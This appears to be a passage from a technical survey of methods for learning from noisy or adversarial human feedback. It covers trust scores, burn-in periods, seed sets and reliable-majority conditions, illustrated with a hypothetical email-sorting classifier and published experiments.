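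SURF extends Dawid and Skene's procedure by estimating both each user's confusion matrix and how often the user is too busy to respond. If a user often leaves the classifier's label alone when the other answers suggest that it is wrong, SURF treats that user's silence as weak evidence that a label is right. The researchers tested it on images of handwritten digits with 15 simulated users. In one setting, the classifier was wrong 75% of the time, and users were wrong half the time and too busy to respond 30% of the time. With ten users assigned to each image, Dawid and Skene's procedure recovered 76% of the true labels, while SURF recovered nearly all of them. SURF did worse than the other methods when users made many errors and the classifier made few.

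SURF also treats the classifier as another user with its own confusion matrix. A classifier that is usually wrong therefore loses influence, whereas in PRUNE it would lower the scores of users who correct it. SURF's approach requires several users for each item. A team with only one opinion per email could still avoid having to interpret silence by adding a "correct" button and scoring only explicit answers.

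Agreement is also uninformative if the learner has memorised the answers it is checking. PRUNE avoids this by making its predictions before it trains on the feedback. The earlier *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017), which covers data with one label per item, compares workers' labels with the predictions of a model already trained on those labels. If the model fitted every label perfectly, every worker would appear to be perfectly accurate. The method works only if the model learns the general pattern and still disagrees with the incorrect labels.

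The method first trains a model on all the labels as if they were correct, which is something like a burn-in period. It then uses that model's predictions to estimate a confusion matrix for each worker. In the second round, it estimates the probability of each category for each item, given who labelled it, and trains a model on those probabilities. Labels from a worker who answers at random now have almost no influence. Like Dawid and Skene's procedure, the method can revise its first-round judgements, whereas PRUNE never goes back to feedback it has already used.

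Khetan and colleagues tested this on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, with 100 simulated workers who were either always right or entirely random. Each photograph had one label, so each worker supplied about 500. After two rounds, the method performed nearly as well as a version that knew the workers' true confusion matrices. It also beat majority voting and Dawid and Skene's procedure on real crowd labels when each photograph had only a few labels. However, the first experiment had no workers with consistent misconceptions, the kind of source that hurt PRUNE's learner most.

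Khetan and colleagues also prove that, for tasks with two categories, the estimated confusion matrices are close to the true ones. The proof requires that workers are wrong less than half the time on average, that the model can learn the task well, and that there are at least 2¹² × m × log(2⁶m/δ) labels, where m is the number of workers and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For five workers and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 180,000 labels. Worst-case guarantees usually require far more data than a method needs in practice, and the photograph experiment succeeded with far fewer labels than its own bound required. But a small support team can't rely on the guarantee, since the whole Newsgroups experiment had only about 2,100 pieces of feedback.

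### Giving less weight to uncertain disagreements

PRUNE counts every disagreement equally, whether the learner was almost certain of its prediction or close to guessing. A model from psychology reduces trust in a source more gradually. Chuang, Zhu and Rogers (2024), in *The Delusional Hedge Algorithm as a Model of Human Learning*, studied how people decide whom to believe when they hear several opinions about something they never see, and seldom find out who was right.

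They started from the hedge algorithm, a standard method for combining advice. Each source builds up a total loss, and its share of the learner's trust is proportional to exp(−η × total loss), where η controls how fast trust changes. When the truth is known, a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss and a right answer adds nothing. When the truth is hidden, the ordinary algorithm leaves trust unchanged. The "delusional" version estimates the missing loss instead:

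loss = α × combined trust in the sources that gave the opposite answer,

where α sets how much these cases count.

Suppose three equally trusted sources give opinions, and one disagrees with the other two. Its loss is 0.67α and theirs is 0.33α each, so the dissenter loses trust. But if the dissenter already holds 80% of the trust and the others hold 10% each, the same votes give it a loss of only 0.2α and them 0.8α each, so the majority loses trust instead. As in PRUNE, the learner's initial beliefs affect which sources it later trusts.

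Chuang and colleagues asked 181 students to imagine being stranded on an island with three other survivors. On each of 100 trials, the survivors looked at a fruit hidden in a box and said whether to eat it fresh or make it into jam. The students never saw the fruit. Depending on their group, they learned the right answer on all, none, or roughly a quarter, half or three quarters of the trials. By design, the three survivors were right about 95%, 86% and 67% of the time. The survivor who was right about 86% of the time always agreed with at least one of the others.

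Students who sometimes saw the right answer rated the best survivor as the most accurate and trustworthy, even if they saw the answer on only a quarter of the trials. Students who never saw it gave the highest ratings to the middle survivor, who was most often in the majority. The delusional hedge made the same error, assigning that survivor 76% of the total trust, while the ordinary hedge kept trust equal across all three.

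In a second experiment, 77 students learned the right answer in the first five trials but not in the next 95. In the first five, one survivor was always right and the other two were always wrong. In the next 95, half the students saw one of the two discredited survivors always side with the trusted one, and they came to rate him above the other discredited survivor. When he sided with the other discredited survivor instead, students rated the two about equally. Five known answers were enough to influence how people interpreted the next 95 trials. A small seed set might have a similar effect on a filter, although the experiment had no group in which the early answers favoured a poor source.

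The delusional hedge describes people, and Chuang and colleagues did not use it to train a classifier. It also needs several opinions on each item, but in the mailbox the sorter's own probabilities could replace the other opinions. If the sorter gives "Tech failure" a probability of 55%, a colleague who chooses "Access request" would lose 0.55 of a point, and at 99% she would lose 0.99. Reliable staff would therefore lose less when the sorter has low confidence, but a wrong prediction made with high confidence would still penalize them heavily.

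### Using a separate judge

Another way to avoid the learner's errors is to have something else judge the feedback. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared the two approaches. Small language models did 30 tasks a day, such as buying something from a simulated web shop, and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own attempts, its performance improved at first and then declined, both in 14-day runs and in runs of up to a year.

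Kongsilp also built a separate judge that read the user's reaction to each attempt and stayed fixed during each run. For two weeks, the final version, which first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, kept four of five models close to the results of training on the true outcomes. Their performance then slowly declined, falling by day 60 to the level of the models that judged themselves. The judge's choices were still accurate, but it accepted so few attempts that the models had little to learn from. Although these judges chose among a model's own attempts and did not rate human sources, PRUNE's nine rounds may be too few to show a similar slow decline.

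*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) also uses a separate judge, but one that scores each answer individually. The paper studies how to train a strong language model on answers from a weaker one, the "teacher". The judge, called a trust function, is a small neural network that uses the teacher's internal activity as it finishes an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. It is trained on questions with known answers, which can come from a different test of the same general type. The strong model then trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. Its own predictions don't affect which answers are chosen, so the method avoids the circularity in PRUNE.

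This worked well on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life. In one case the teacher was right only 43.1% of the time. The strong model scored 73.8% before any training and 74.7% after training on a random selection of the teacher's answers. It scored 76.7% when trained on answers on which two weak teachers agreed, and 80.9% when trained on answers chosen with the trust function, close to the 81.2% it reached with the true answers. On chess puzzles the results depended on the teacher. With one family of models, the largest student scored 44.1% when trained on the filtered answers and 39.9% when trained on the official solutions. With another family, the largest student scored only 41.5% with the filtered answers, compared with 54.5% with the official solutions.

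Part of the benefit may come from the kind of example the trust function selects. In chess, it favoured easier puzzles. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave other students unfiltered answers to puzzles of the same difficulty, which helped the smaller models but not the larger ones. Some answers that the trust function accepted, even though they differed from the official solution, were also good moves. When the researchers replaced them with the official moves, the students did slightly worse.

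The method also includes a way to choose the cut-off, whereas Lockhart and colleagues set theirs at 0.3 without explanation. The researchers check a small sample of answers against the truth. For each possible cut-off, they take the share of wrong answers among the n sampled answers above it and add a margin of √(log(1/δ)/2n), where δ is the accepted chance of underestimating the error rate. They then choose the cut-off that keeps the most answers while this total stays within a target. For example, if the target is 10% and δ is 5%, 4 wrong answers out of 200 give a total of 10.7% (2% plus a margin of 8.7%), which is too high. With 6 wrong out of 300, the margin falls to 7.1% and the total to 9.1%, which meets the target. In the researchers' example, a 10% target led to a cut-off of 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the answers.

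Scoring individual answers would let the team keep the good labels of a colleague who is confused about only some categories. But a trust function must be trained on questions with known answers, and it became less accurate when the researchers moved it to a different type of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also requires access to the source's internal activity, which is possible for a language model but not for a person. The support team could train a similar model on verified emails to predict whether a label is right from the email's text, the label and the staff member who chose it.

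## Deciding whether to accept all feedback at first

A support team with no separate judge has to score its staff by comparing their feedback with the sorter's own predictions, which are least accurate at the start. Whether the team should wait before filtering feedback depends on how well those early trust scores measure each person's reliability.

### Why early trust scores reveal so little

Suppose a learner is right on a share a of items, a source is right on a share p, and there are K categories. The two agree when both are right, which has probability ap, or when both make the same mistake. If they err independently and spread their errors evenly over the K − 1 wrong categories, then

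expected agreement = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)/(K − 1).

The mailbox has four categories. If the sorter labels a fraction a of emails correctly, a perfect source (p = 1) agrees with it on that same fraction. A random source (p = 0.25) agrees with it on a quarter of emails, whatever the sorter's accuracy. The gap between the two sources' expected scores is therefore a − 0.25.

The table below combines this gap with Lockhart and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 and the evidence from one round of their Newsgroups experiment, about 47 answers per source. The accuracies are invented for illustration, so the table does not estimate what happened in that experiment.

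| Sorter's accuracy | Expected score of a perfect source | Gap to a random source | Chance that the filter rejects the perfect source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 82% |
| 35% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 28% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.60 | Practically zero |

If the sorter is right 35% of the time and the pool contains four perfect sources, the chance of rejecting at least one of them after the first round is 73%. PRUNE would keep scoring a rejected source, so she could return later, but until then the sorter would train without her corrections.

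Smaller differences between sources shrink in the same way. A proof in *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) contains the formula for two workers who label the same items, and rearranges it as

expected agreement = 1/K + K/(K − 1) × (a − 1/K) × (p − 1/K).

When the learner replaces one worker, the score reflects the source's margin over chance multiplied by the learner's. The expected scores of two colleagues who are right 90% and 60% of the time would differ by 0.24 if the sorter were 85% accurate, but by only 0.04 if it were 35% accurate. If the sorter did worse than chance, less accurate colleagues would score higher. At 20% sorter accuracy, a source that is always right would score 0.20, one that guesses at random 0.25, and one that is always wrong 0.27.

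The formula overestimates how well real learners can judge sources, because their errors are rarely independent or evenly spread. Suppose the four categories are equally common, and the sorter gets three of them right but files every tech failure under "Access request". Its accuracy is 75%, which is comfortably high enough according to the formula. But a perfect source scores 0.75 against this sorter, while a colleague with the same misconception scores 1. The sorter would therefore rank the colleague above the perfect source, and collecting more answers would only make that wrong ranking more certain.

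Dekel and Shamir, in *Vox Populi*, give a condition under which an imperfect learner still ranks sources correctly. They consider tasks with two categories, one label per item and a model trained on everyone's labels. If each source is equally likely to be wrong on any item, its expected rate of disagreement with the model is

e + s(1 − 2e),

where e is the model's error rate and s is the source's. As long as the model is wrong less than half the time, a source with more errors also has more disagreements. The sorter in the last example breaks the other part of the condition, because the confused colleague makes all his errors on one category.

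### Two jobs and four designs

A burn-in period trains the learner and gathers evidence about the sources. In the illustration, the training matters more. If the sorter's accuracy stays at 35%, waiting for four rounds of answers lowers the chance of rejecting a perfect source from 28% to about 8%. Raising the sorter's accuracy to 50% lowers that chance to 0.4% after a single round.

The team can do these jobs together, do only one of them, or use verified examples to avoid the need for either.

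| Design | Does the learner train on all early feedback? | Do early answers count towards trust? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and score | Yes | Yes | Early scores reflect the learner's mistakes |
| Train, then start the scores afresh | Yes | No | Discards evidence about the sources |
| Score, but hold the feedback back | No | Yes | The learner doesn't improve while it is scoring |
| Start from a seed set and filter at once | No | Yes | Someone has to verify the examples |

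**Train and score.** Lockhart and colleagues used this burn-in period. Its trust scores include early rounds when the learner was inaccurate. This does little harm if every source has been present throughout, because all their scores fall together, but it can do a lot of harm when a new source arrives. Suppose the sorter's accuracy over four rounds is 35%, 55%, 75% and 85%. Four perfect members of staff who were there from the start will score about 0.63, while an equally good colleague who joins for the fourth round will score about 0.85. The mean of the five scores is 0.67, so the mean rule would drop all four of the original staff.

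Resetting the scores after the initial training, so that every source is scored only on recent answers, removes this unfairness but leaves each source with a shorter record when filtering begins. Rechecking the early answers with the improved sorter is an unreliable way to recover them, because the sorter trained on those answers and may have memorised the wrong ones.

Dekel and Shamir avoid this by splitting the data in two and using each half to decide which sources to remove from the other. They did this so that standard guarantees would still apply when they retrained on the cleaned data, but the split also ensures that no model is used to judge answers it was trained on. The proof by Khetan and colleagues similarly assumes that each step uses fresh examples. The support team could split its stored emails in the same way, training one temporary sorter on each half.

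Apart from the split, Dekel and Shamir's procedure trains a model on all the data, removes the sources who disagree with it too often, and trains again. Their analysis suggests that this can help even when sources label fewer than one item each on average. Suppose the sources' rates of disagreement with an ideal version of the model are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that the average is 50%. Among sources who labelled a single item and agreed with the model on it, the average rate is about 33%. The test removes more bad sources than good ones, but it still removes many good ones, which a large crowd can spare and a team of five can't.

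A team could also gather more evidence by having two people label each email during the burn-in period. Khetan and colleagues studied whether a fixed budget of labels is better spent on labelling more items once or fewer items repeatedly. According to their theory, for two categories and equally accurate workers, one label per item is better once accuracy reaches 82.5%. In their experiments, single labels were best even when workers were much less accurate. Their method uses the model as a second opinion, which helps little while the model is close to chance, so a team with a very weak sorter may still gain from labelling some emails twice.

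During burn-in, the learner can make predictions and score its sources while their answers are held in storage, so that no bad feedback reaches it. When the team turns on the filter, it releases the stored answers from the sources it has come to trust, so this data is delayed but not lost. However, the learner's accuracy stays where the seed set left it during burn-in, so a sorter with a consistent mistake would keep penalising everyone who corrects it. This design suits a learner that is already moderately accurate and an operator for whom a period of bad outputs would be a serious problem.

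**A learner can start from a seed set and filter at once.** The verified examples in the set can raise its accuracy before it judges any source. In the illustration, a seed set that brought the sorter to 50% accuracy would make a burn-in period almost unnecessary for telling perfect sources from random ones. Lockhart and colleagues used both a seed set and a burn-in period.

A few verified answers can also make up for a large share of unreliable labellers. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) studied tasks with two categories and a large pool of labellers, some of them perfect and the rest free to behave in any way, including colluding. If clearly more than half are perfect, their algorithm needs no verified answers. If a smaller share α is perfect, it needs at most 2/α verified answers, which is ten when a fifth are perfect. When 40% are perfect,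 one verified answer is enough.

A single verified answer can turn a minority of perfect labellers into a majority. Suppose 40 labellers out of 100 are perfect, and 25 of the others get a verified item wrong. Once the algorithm excludes those 25, the perfect labellers are 40 out of the remaining 75. This works only if many bad labellers get the item wrong and the algorithm can give the same item to several people, which the mailbox doesn't allow in normal work.

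Awasthi and colleagues also consider pools with no perfect labellers. Suppose good labellers are wrong on at most 5% of items and bad ones on at least 20%. If at least half the labellers are good, an algorithm can, with high probability, identify exactly which ones are good. But the good labellers may all be wrong on the same 5% of items.

### Letting trust develop gradually

A learner can also begin by trusting all sources equally and adjust that trust as it learns, so nobody has to decide when the burn-in period ends. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, TriTrust-PBRL, for teaching simulated robots. A source watches two clips of a robot's behaviour and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score clips, and the robot practises whatever scores well. The sources then compare new clips of the robot, so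 an error in the reward model changes both what the robot does and what the sources see next.

Each source k has a *signed trust* αₖ, which can be negative. If the reward model gives clips i and j the scores Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the probability that source k prefers clip i is

σ(αₖΔ), where Δ = Rᵢ − Rⱼ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When clip i scores two points higher than the other clip, a source with a trust of 1 should prefer clip i 88% of the time. A source with a trust of 0 should prefer it half the time, and one with a trust of −1 only 12% of the time. Negative trust means the source usually picks the worse clip, so the reward model can learn from the reverse of its answers, whereas a filter like PRUNE could only discard them.

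Training adjusts the scores and the trusts together to make the sources' actual choices as probable as possible. With y = 1 if the source chose clip i and y = 0 if it chose clip j, the loss is

−Σ [y log σ(αₖΔ) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(αₖΔ))],

summed over all sources and their comparisons. The gradient, which determines how a source's trust changes, is

Σ (σ(αₖΔ) − y)Δ,

summed over that source's comparisons. Training moves trust in the opposite direction to the gradient. Suppose a source's trust is 0 and clip i scores two points higher. If the source picks clip i, the gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so trust rises. If it picks clip j, the gradient is +1, so trust falls. A random source's choices cancel out on average, and if its trust has drifted away from zero, the average push is back towards zero.

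When the reward model gives both clips the same score, Δ is zero and the source's choice has no effect on its trust. The method uses this to create something like a burn-in period. It starts by scoring every clip zero and trusting every source equally. At first, only the reward model can learn, and it learns equally from every source. Once it scores some clips higher than others, the trust in different sources starts to diverge. Hosseini and colleagues stress that these are not two phases, because every training step updates both the scores and the trusts, and only the relative size of the updates changes.

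The working version needs three adjustments:

1. It squeezes each trust into the range from −1 to 1 and divides it by the largest in the pool. Every raw trust starts at 0.01, which would otherwise leave the reward model with almost nothing to learn from.
2. It gives each source an extra weight proportional to the size of its trust, so a source at half the maximum trust pulls on the reward model a quarter as hard as one at the maximum.
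3. It keeps the two kinds of update separate, so that the extra weight doesn't feed back into the trust it came from.

### The reliable-majority condition

The choices alone do not determine the sign of the scores. If every score and every trust value changes sign, each product αₖΔ stays the same, and so do all the probabilities. A reward model that reverses all the correct scores and gives positive trust values to the adversaries therefore fits the recorded choices exactly as well as the correct model. A robot trained on it would learn to do the opposite of what its teachers wanted.

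The agreement formula has the same ambiguity. With two categories, a learner that is right 80% of the time and a source that is right 90% of the time agree on 74% of items, but so do a learner that is right 20% of the time and a source that is right 10% of the time. *Spectral Methods meet EM* resolves this by assuming that workers are better than chance on average and reversing all the estimates if their average is below chance.

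TriTrust-PBRL gives all sources equal weight at first, so whichever group is larger, reliable or adversarial, sets the reward model's initial direction. The trust updates then reinforce that direction. This gives the right result only if reliable sources outnumber adversarial ones, which is the reliable-majority condition.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this in simulations without a robot. In each run, four sources each compared 256 pairs of abstract "clips" whose true scores were known, and no two sources judged the same pair. The researchers compared the start at zero with one in which the reward model gave clips large random scores before it was trained on any feedback. They counted a run as successful if the learned scores correlated above 0.5 with the true ones, and repeated each setting 200 times.

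| Sources | Success from a zero start | Success from a large random start |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

When trust started at zero and the fourth source was random, the reliable sources ended with an average trust of 0.88 and the random source ended close to zero. When the fourth source was adversarial, the reliable sources averaged 0.84 and the adversarial source averaged −0.84.

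Hosseini and colleagues attribute the random start's failures to its arbitrary direction. The first trust updates favour whichever sources happen to agree with that direction, and later updates lock it in. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, so this doesn't explain success rates as low as 18%, or why the random start did better when most sources were adversarial.

The update rule suggests a further reason. If a reward model starts with large random reward estimates, its predictions are confident but no better than guesses, and the correction lowers its trust in every source. The first correction would be about 0.04, by a rough calculation from the published settings. Every trust value starts at 0.01, so all of them would become negative, and the reward model would then learn the reverse of what most sources said. If the initial estimates were about a third as large,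 the first correction would be about 0.007, too small to make any trust value negative. The experiments are consistent with this. When the initial estimates were no larger than that, the method succeeded in at least 92% of runs in every pool where reliable sources outnumbered adversarial ones.

The learner therefore doesn't need to start at exactly zero, and the researchers say that the initial outputs of an ordinary untrained network are small enough. But it must not begin judging its sources with strong, unfounded predictions, as a sorter trained on a small, unrepresentative seed set might.

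In a larger test, Hosseini and colleagues ran all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial sources in a pool of ten. When reliable sources outnumbered adversarial ones, the zero start succeeded in about 99% of runs on average and the random start in about 57%. When the two were tied, the zero start did about as well as chance, and when adversarial sources outnumbered reliable ones, the learned direction was wrong. Random sources barely moved this boundary, although a large number of them made it less sharp. Reliable sources therefore don't have to make up more than half the pool. For example, the zero start succeeded in every run with a pool of two reliable sources, one adversarial source and one random source.

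The researchers also tried milder adversaries in pools with three reliable sources. Starting trust at zero led to the right direction in every run. A source that opposed the truth weakly but steadily ended with weakly negative trust, and one that opposed it at random half the time ended with trust near zero. Trust in a source that opposed the truth a quarter of the time was briefly negative before settling at a slightly positive value. Fixing trust permanently during that early period would have reversed the answers of a source that was right more often than not. In all cases, trust settled within the first few dozen of 400 training steps.

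### Results with simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues then tested the complete loop by adding their method to PEBBLE, an existing system that treats all feedback alike. They compared it with plain PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, two methods designed to handle individual wrong answers. The main comparisons used four simulated sources, each judging its own pairs of clips, and averaged the results over ten runs.

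TriTrust-PBRL did much better than the other methods when one of the four sources was an adversary. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, it succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. In a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run, TriTrust-PBRL earned about 800 points, and RIME, the next best, earned about 570. When a random source replaced the adversary, every method learned to sweep, and TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller on both tasks.

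An adversary could even be more useful than a random source. The researchers trained a walking robot with five feedback sources, two of them reliable and two random. After 500 comparisons, the robot earned 533 points when the fifth source was adversarial and 263 when it was random. The pool with the adversary did better in three of the four such pairs, although the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. In pools dominated by adversaries, more feedback didn't improve results as it did in other pools.

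On the same task, with two reliable sources, two random ones and an adversary, the full method earned about 950 points. Without the extra weights, it levelled off at about 550 because the random sources kept influencing the reward model. A version that estimated each source's probability of answering correctly, as Dawid and Skene's procedure does, learned more slowly and reached about 850 before becoming unstable.

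These results support equal treatment at the start, but they don't show that a gradual transition is better than a separate burn-in period, because none of the compared methods had a burn-in period. RIME and MCP were also at a disadvantage because they were not built to handle a consistent adversary. Each simulated source behaved the same way throughout, and reliable sources outnumbered adversaries in all the comparisons with other methods. The method gives each source a single trust value, so it can reverse the answers of a source that is always wrong but can't correct one that confuses only two categories.

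### When initial acceptance helps, and when it backfires

Accepting all feedback at first helps when the learner starts out weak and unfiltered feedback will improve it. The learner is weak in this sense if its accuracy is close to chance, overall or in one category, so that even reliable sources would score poorly. Unfiltered feedback will improve it if the correct label is the most common one in each category, despite the errors. An email sorter with a small seed set and five staff, one of whom confuses tech failures with access requests, meets both conditions if everyone handles an equal share of the emails. Four fifths of the labels on tech failures will be correct, so the sorter can learn the category and then recognise who is mislabelling it.

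The benefit depends on how many labels each side supplies, not how many people are on it. If the confused colleague works on the technical help desk and handles two thirds of the tech failures, most of the labels in that category will be wrong, even though four of the five staff are reliable. The sorter will learn his version and trust the others less when they correct it. Hosseini and colleagues' simulated sources all judged the same number of pairs, so counting sources was enough. In a real team, the operators could assign emails at random during the burn-in period, as Lockhart and colleagues did, or give each person's labels the same total weight in each category.

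A burn-in period is unnecessary when the learner can already tell good sources from bad ones. Testing the sorter on fifty verified emails, spread over the four categories, would show roughly how accurate it is and whether it does badly on any one category. If it is right well over half the time and its errors follow no pattern, one round of answers should be enough to separate reliable sources from random ones. There is also less reason to wait when there are many categories, as in the Reuters experiment, or when the crowd is so large that losing some good sources does little harm.

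Accepting all feedback at first backfires when more sources repeat the same mistake than give the right answer. In the runs with three adversaries and one reliable source, treating all sources equally at first almost always led to the wrong result. The random start did better, but a team would only have reason to choose it if it already knew that most of its sources were adversarial, and then it could simply reverse their answers. A team that doubts its majority should verify some answers before it trains on any feedback. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using such outside evidence to settle which sources to trust, but they did not test this.

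## Keeping early bad feedback from doing lasting harm

Bad early feedback can damage the learner, its trust scores or both. Once feedback is filtered by trust score, damaged scores are the more serious problem, because they can block the corrections that would repair the learner.

### How one more confused person can reverse the filter

Suppose the four categories are equally common, and five staff members each handle an equal share of every category. Some swap "Tech failure" and "Access request" but label "Billing" and "Wrong mailbox" correctly. During the burn-in period, the sorter trains on everyone's labels and learns the most common label for each type of email. The team then turns on the mean rule, which keeps only the sources that score above the pool's average.

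If one of the five people is confused, 80% of the labels on tech failures are correct, so the sorter learns the category properly. It agrees with the four reliable people on every email and with the confused one on half of them. The average score is 0.9, and the filter drops the confused person, who scores 0.5.

If three people are confused, the wrong label outnumbers the right one 60 to 40 in both swapped categories, and the sorter learns the swap. It now agrees with the three confused people on every email and with the two reliable people on only half, so the filter drops the reliable people. After that, every label the sorter receives in these two categories is wrong. The sorter misfiles half of all emails but still agrees perfectly with everyone whose feedback it receives.

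| Confused staff | Correct labels on tech failures | Score of reliable staff | Score of confused staff | Average score | The filter drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 80% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | The confused person |
| Two of five | 60% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Both confused people |
| Three of five | 40% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | Both reliable people |

The list of scores is the same whether two or three people are confused (three people at 1 and two at 0.5), so we cannot tell from the scores which group is right. If three are confused, a longer burn-in period would not help, because the reliable-majority condition fails in the two categories those three people swap. A seed set or some random errors would move the tipping point but would not remove it.

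The sorter can recover from bad early labels if the filter is off. Suppose the burn-in period brings in 100 tech failures, 60 with the wrong label and 40 with the right one, and three reliable people then join the team, so that five of the eight staff are reliable. With the filter off, every eight tech failures bring in five correct labels and three wrong ones, so a sorter that simply counts labels would return to the right answer after a little over 80 emails. With the filter on, the newcomers score only 0.5 because they are compared with the sorter's wrong predictions, so the filter rejects them and the sorter never recovers.

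A sorter that counts labels can unlearn an error as easily as it learned it, but a neural network might not, even if every later label is correct.

### An experiment with early errors and later correction

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, trained learners on misleading feedback first and correct feedback afterwards. They propose a framework called Monitor-Trust-Regulator, which judges feedback by how the learner responds to it. A monitor measures how steadily the learner's behaviour changes, a trust estimator turns those measurements into a weight w between 0 and 1, and a regulator scales each update by that weight:

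new parameters = old parameters − η × w × gradient,

where η is the learning rate, the usual size of a step. The weight belongs to a piece of experience, not to a source.

In their experiment with labels, the researchers used only the measuring part of the framework. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to recognise digits. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 training steps, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. They used correct labels for the remaining 14,000 steps, and the network reached about 98% accuracy.

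Zhang and colleagues also tracked the network's predictive entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to digit i. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one digit and about 2.3 when all ten digits are equally likely. The network's entropy fell quickly while the labels were wrong and stayed low after they were corrected. They conclude that the network's beliefs had not recovered even though its performance had, which they call "epistemic lock-in".

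A simpler explanation is that a network that recognises digits well is usually sure of its answers, so its entropy should be low whatever happened early in training. If it gave 98% probability to its chosen digit and divided the rest evenly among the other nine, its entropy would be about 0.14. Showing that the wrong labels had left a trace would require training the same network on correct labels throughout and finding a different pattern, and the paper reports no such run. The rapid early fall in entropy isn't a sign of harm either, because calling every 3 an 8 is a consistent rule that a network can learn as confidently as the true one.

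The paper also reports that entropy distinguished steps in the corrupted phase from later steps with an AUROC of 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen corrupted step had an 81% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. But all the corrupted steps came first, and entropy normally falls as a classifier trains, so the same measure might separate the first 30% of steps from the rest even in a run with no wrong labels. The risk score was entropy itself, so high entropy marked the corrupted phase, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low entropy reveals lock-in.

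The accuracy figure is better evidence, and it suggests that the network recovered. If the digits are equally common, 3s and 5s make up a fifth of the test images. Even if all the remaining errors were on 3s and 5s, the network would misclassify only a tenth of those images, after 6,000 steps of being trained to misclassify all of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the full framework on a simulated cheetah learning to run by trial and error with PPO, a standard algorithm. The monitor tracked how far the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) drifted between updates, how consistently it preferred the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuated. Every 1,000 steps, the system divided experiences into a stable group and an unstable one. An experience's trust was the probability that it belonged to the stable group.

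In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training, so good running earned a penalty, and then restored the true rewards. Average trust was low at first and rose steadily after the change, so the early bad feedback did not keep trust low permanently. In another test, they corrupted rewards in the middle of training, replacing 30% of them with random values. Trust fell to a low but steady level and recovered when the corruption stopped. But an agent can come to trust new experience without undoing what it learned from the old. The paper gives no running scores for the test with reversed rewards, so it doesn't show whether the cheetah ended up running as well as one trained on true rewards from the start.

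The paper reports running scores only for random corruption. With 30% of rewards replaced, the framework raised the average from 805 to 854, a small gain given that scores varied by more than 100 points between runs. The worst result improved more, from 383 to 634. When the corruption affected only certain states, such as those beyond a given position, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

A team with a confused majority could not rely on this method. It detects unsteady learning, and the sorter would learn very steadily from three people who make the same mistake every time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the learner's internal signals may be useless against adversaries who adapt.

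### When early training leaves a permanent mark

In some other experiments, early training did permanent damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to classify small photographs into ten categories. They blurred the images at first, then trained each network for 160 more passes on sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up, and its final error rate was up to three times the normal one. A 40-pass blur did the most harm during the early phase of rapid learning and almost none later. The researchers compare this to critical periods in animals, when a temporary loss of vision can impair sight for life.

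Wrong labels did not have this effect. When Achille and colleagues shuffled the category names instead of blurring the images, the network quickly returned to normal performance after the correction. A shuffle is an extreme version of a confused source, since every label in a category is wrong in the same way. Blurring teaches the network to ignore fine detail, but with shuffled names it still has to learn to tell the same ten kinds of image apart, and most of what it learns remains useful once the names are right.

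Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did find lasting harm from wrong labels on the same collection of photographs. Every image started with a random wrong label, and the researchers corrected some of these after each of the first 1,000 passes. The last 1,500 passes used only correct labels. The network fitted the training images almost perfectly but misclassified 19.2% of new ones, compared with 14.8% for a network that had correct labels throughout. When the researchers drew new random labels at every pass, the error rate was 16.8%.

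The most likely reason for the difference is that Igl and colleagues gave each image its own wrong label. A network can fit such labels only by memorising individual images, which helps little with new ones. The two studies also used different training methods, so this explanation is not certain. If it is right, a confused majority is the greater danger to a filter's trust scores, but a network may recover from it more easily once correct labels arrive.

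Early training that was partly useful did more harm than early training that was useless. Igl and colleagues trained networks on flawed data for 700 passes, then on correct data for another 800. After the flawed phase, they measured how useful the networks' internal features were for the real task. Features that supported only about 30% accuracy hardly affected the final result, but features that supported about 60% made it markedly worse. They attribute this to networks reusing old features that work moderately well instead of learning better ones. Similarly, Achille and colleagues found that replacing the early training images with pure noise did less damage than blurring them.

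In Igl and colleagues' main experiment, the network lost the most accuracy when it started with a small part of the dataset and more images were added after each pass. It ended up misclassifying 23.4% of new images, even though none of the training labels were wrong. A feedback-retrain loop trains in much the same way when it uses *warm starts*, meaning that each round continues from the previous round's network. So a team whose learner performs poorly after a burn-in period can't assume that bad feedback is the cause. Retraining from scratch on all the stored data would avoid the warm-start problem, but it takes more computing.

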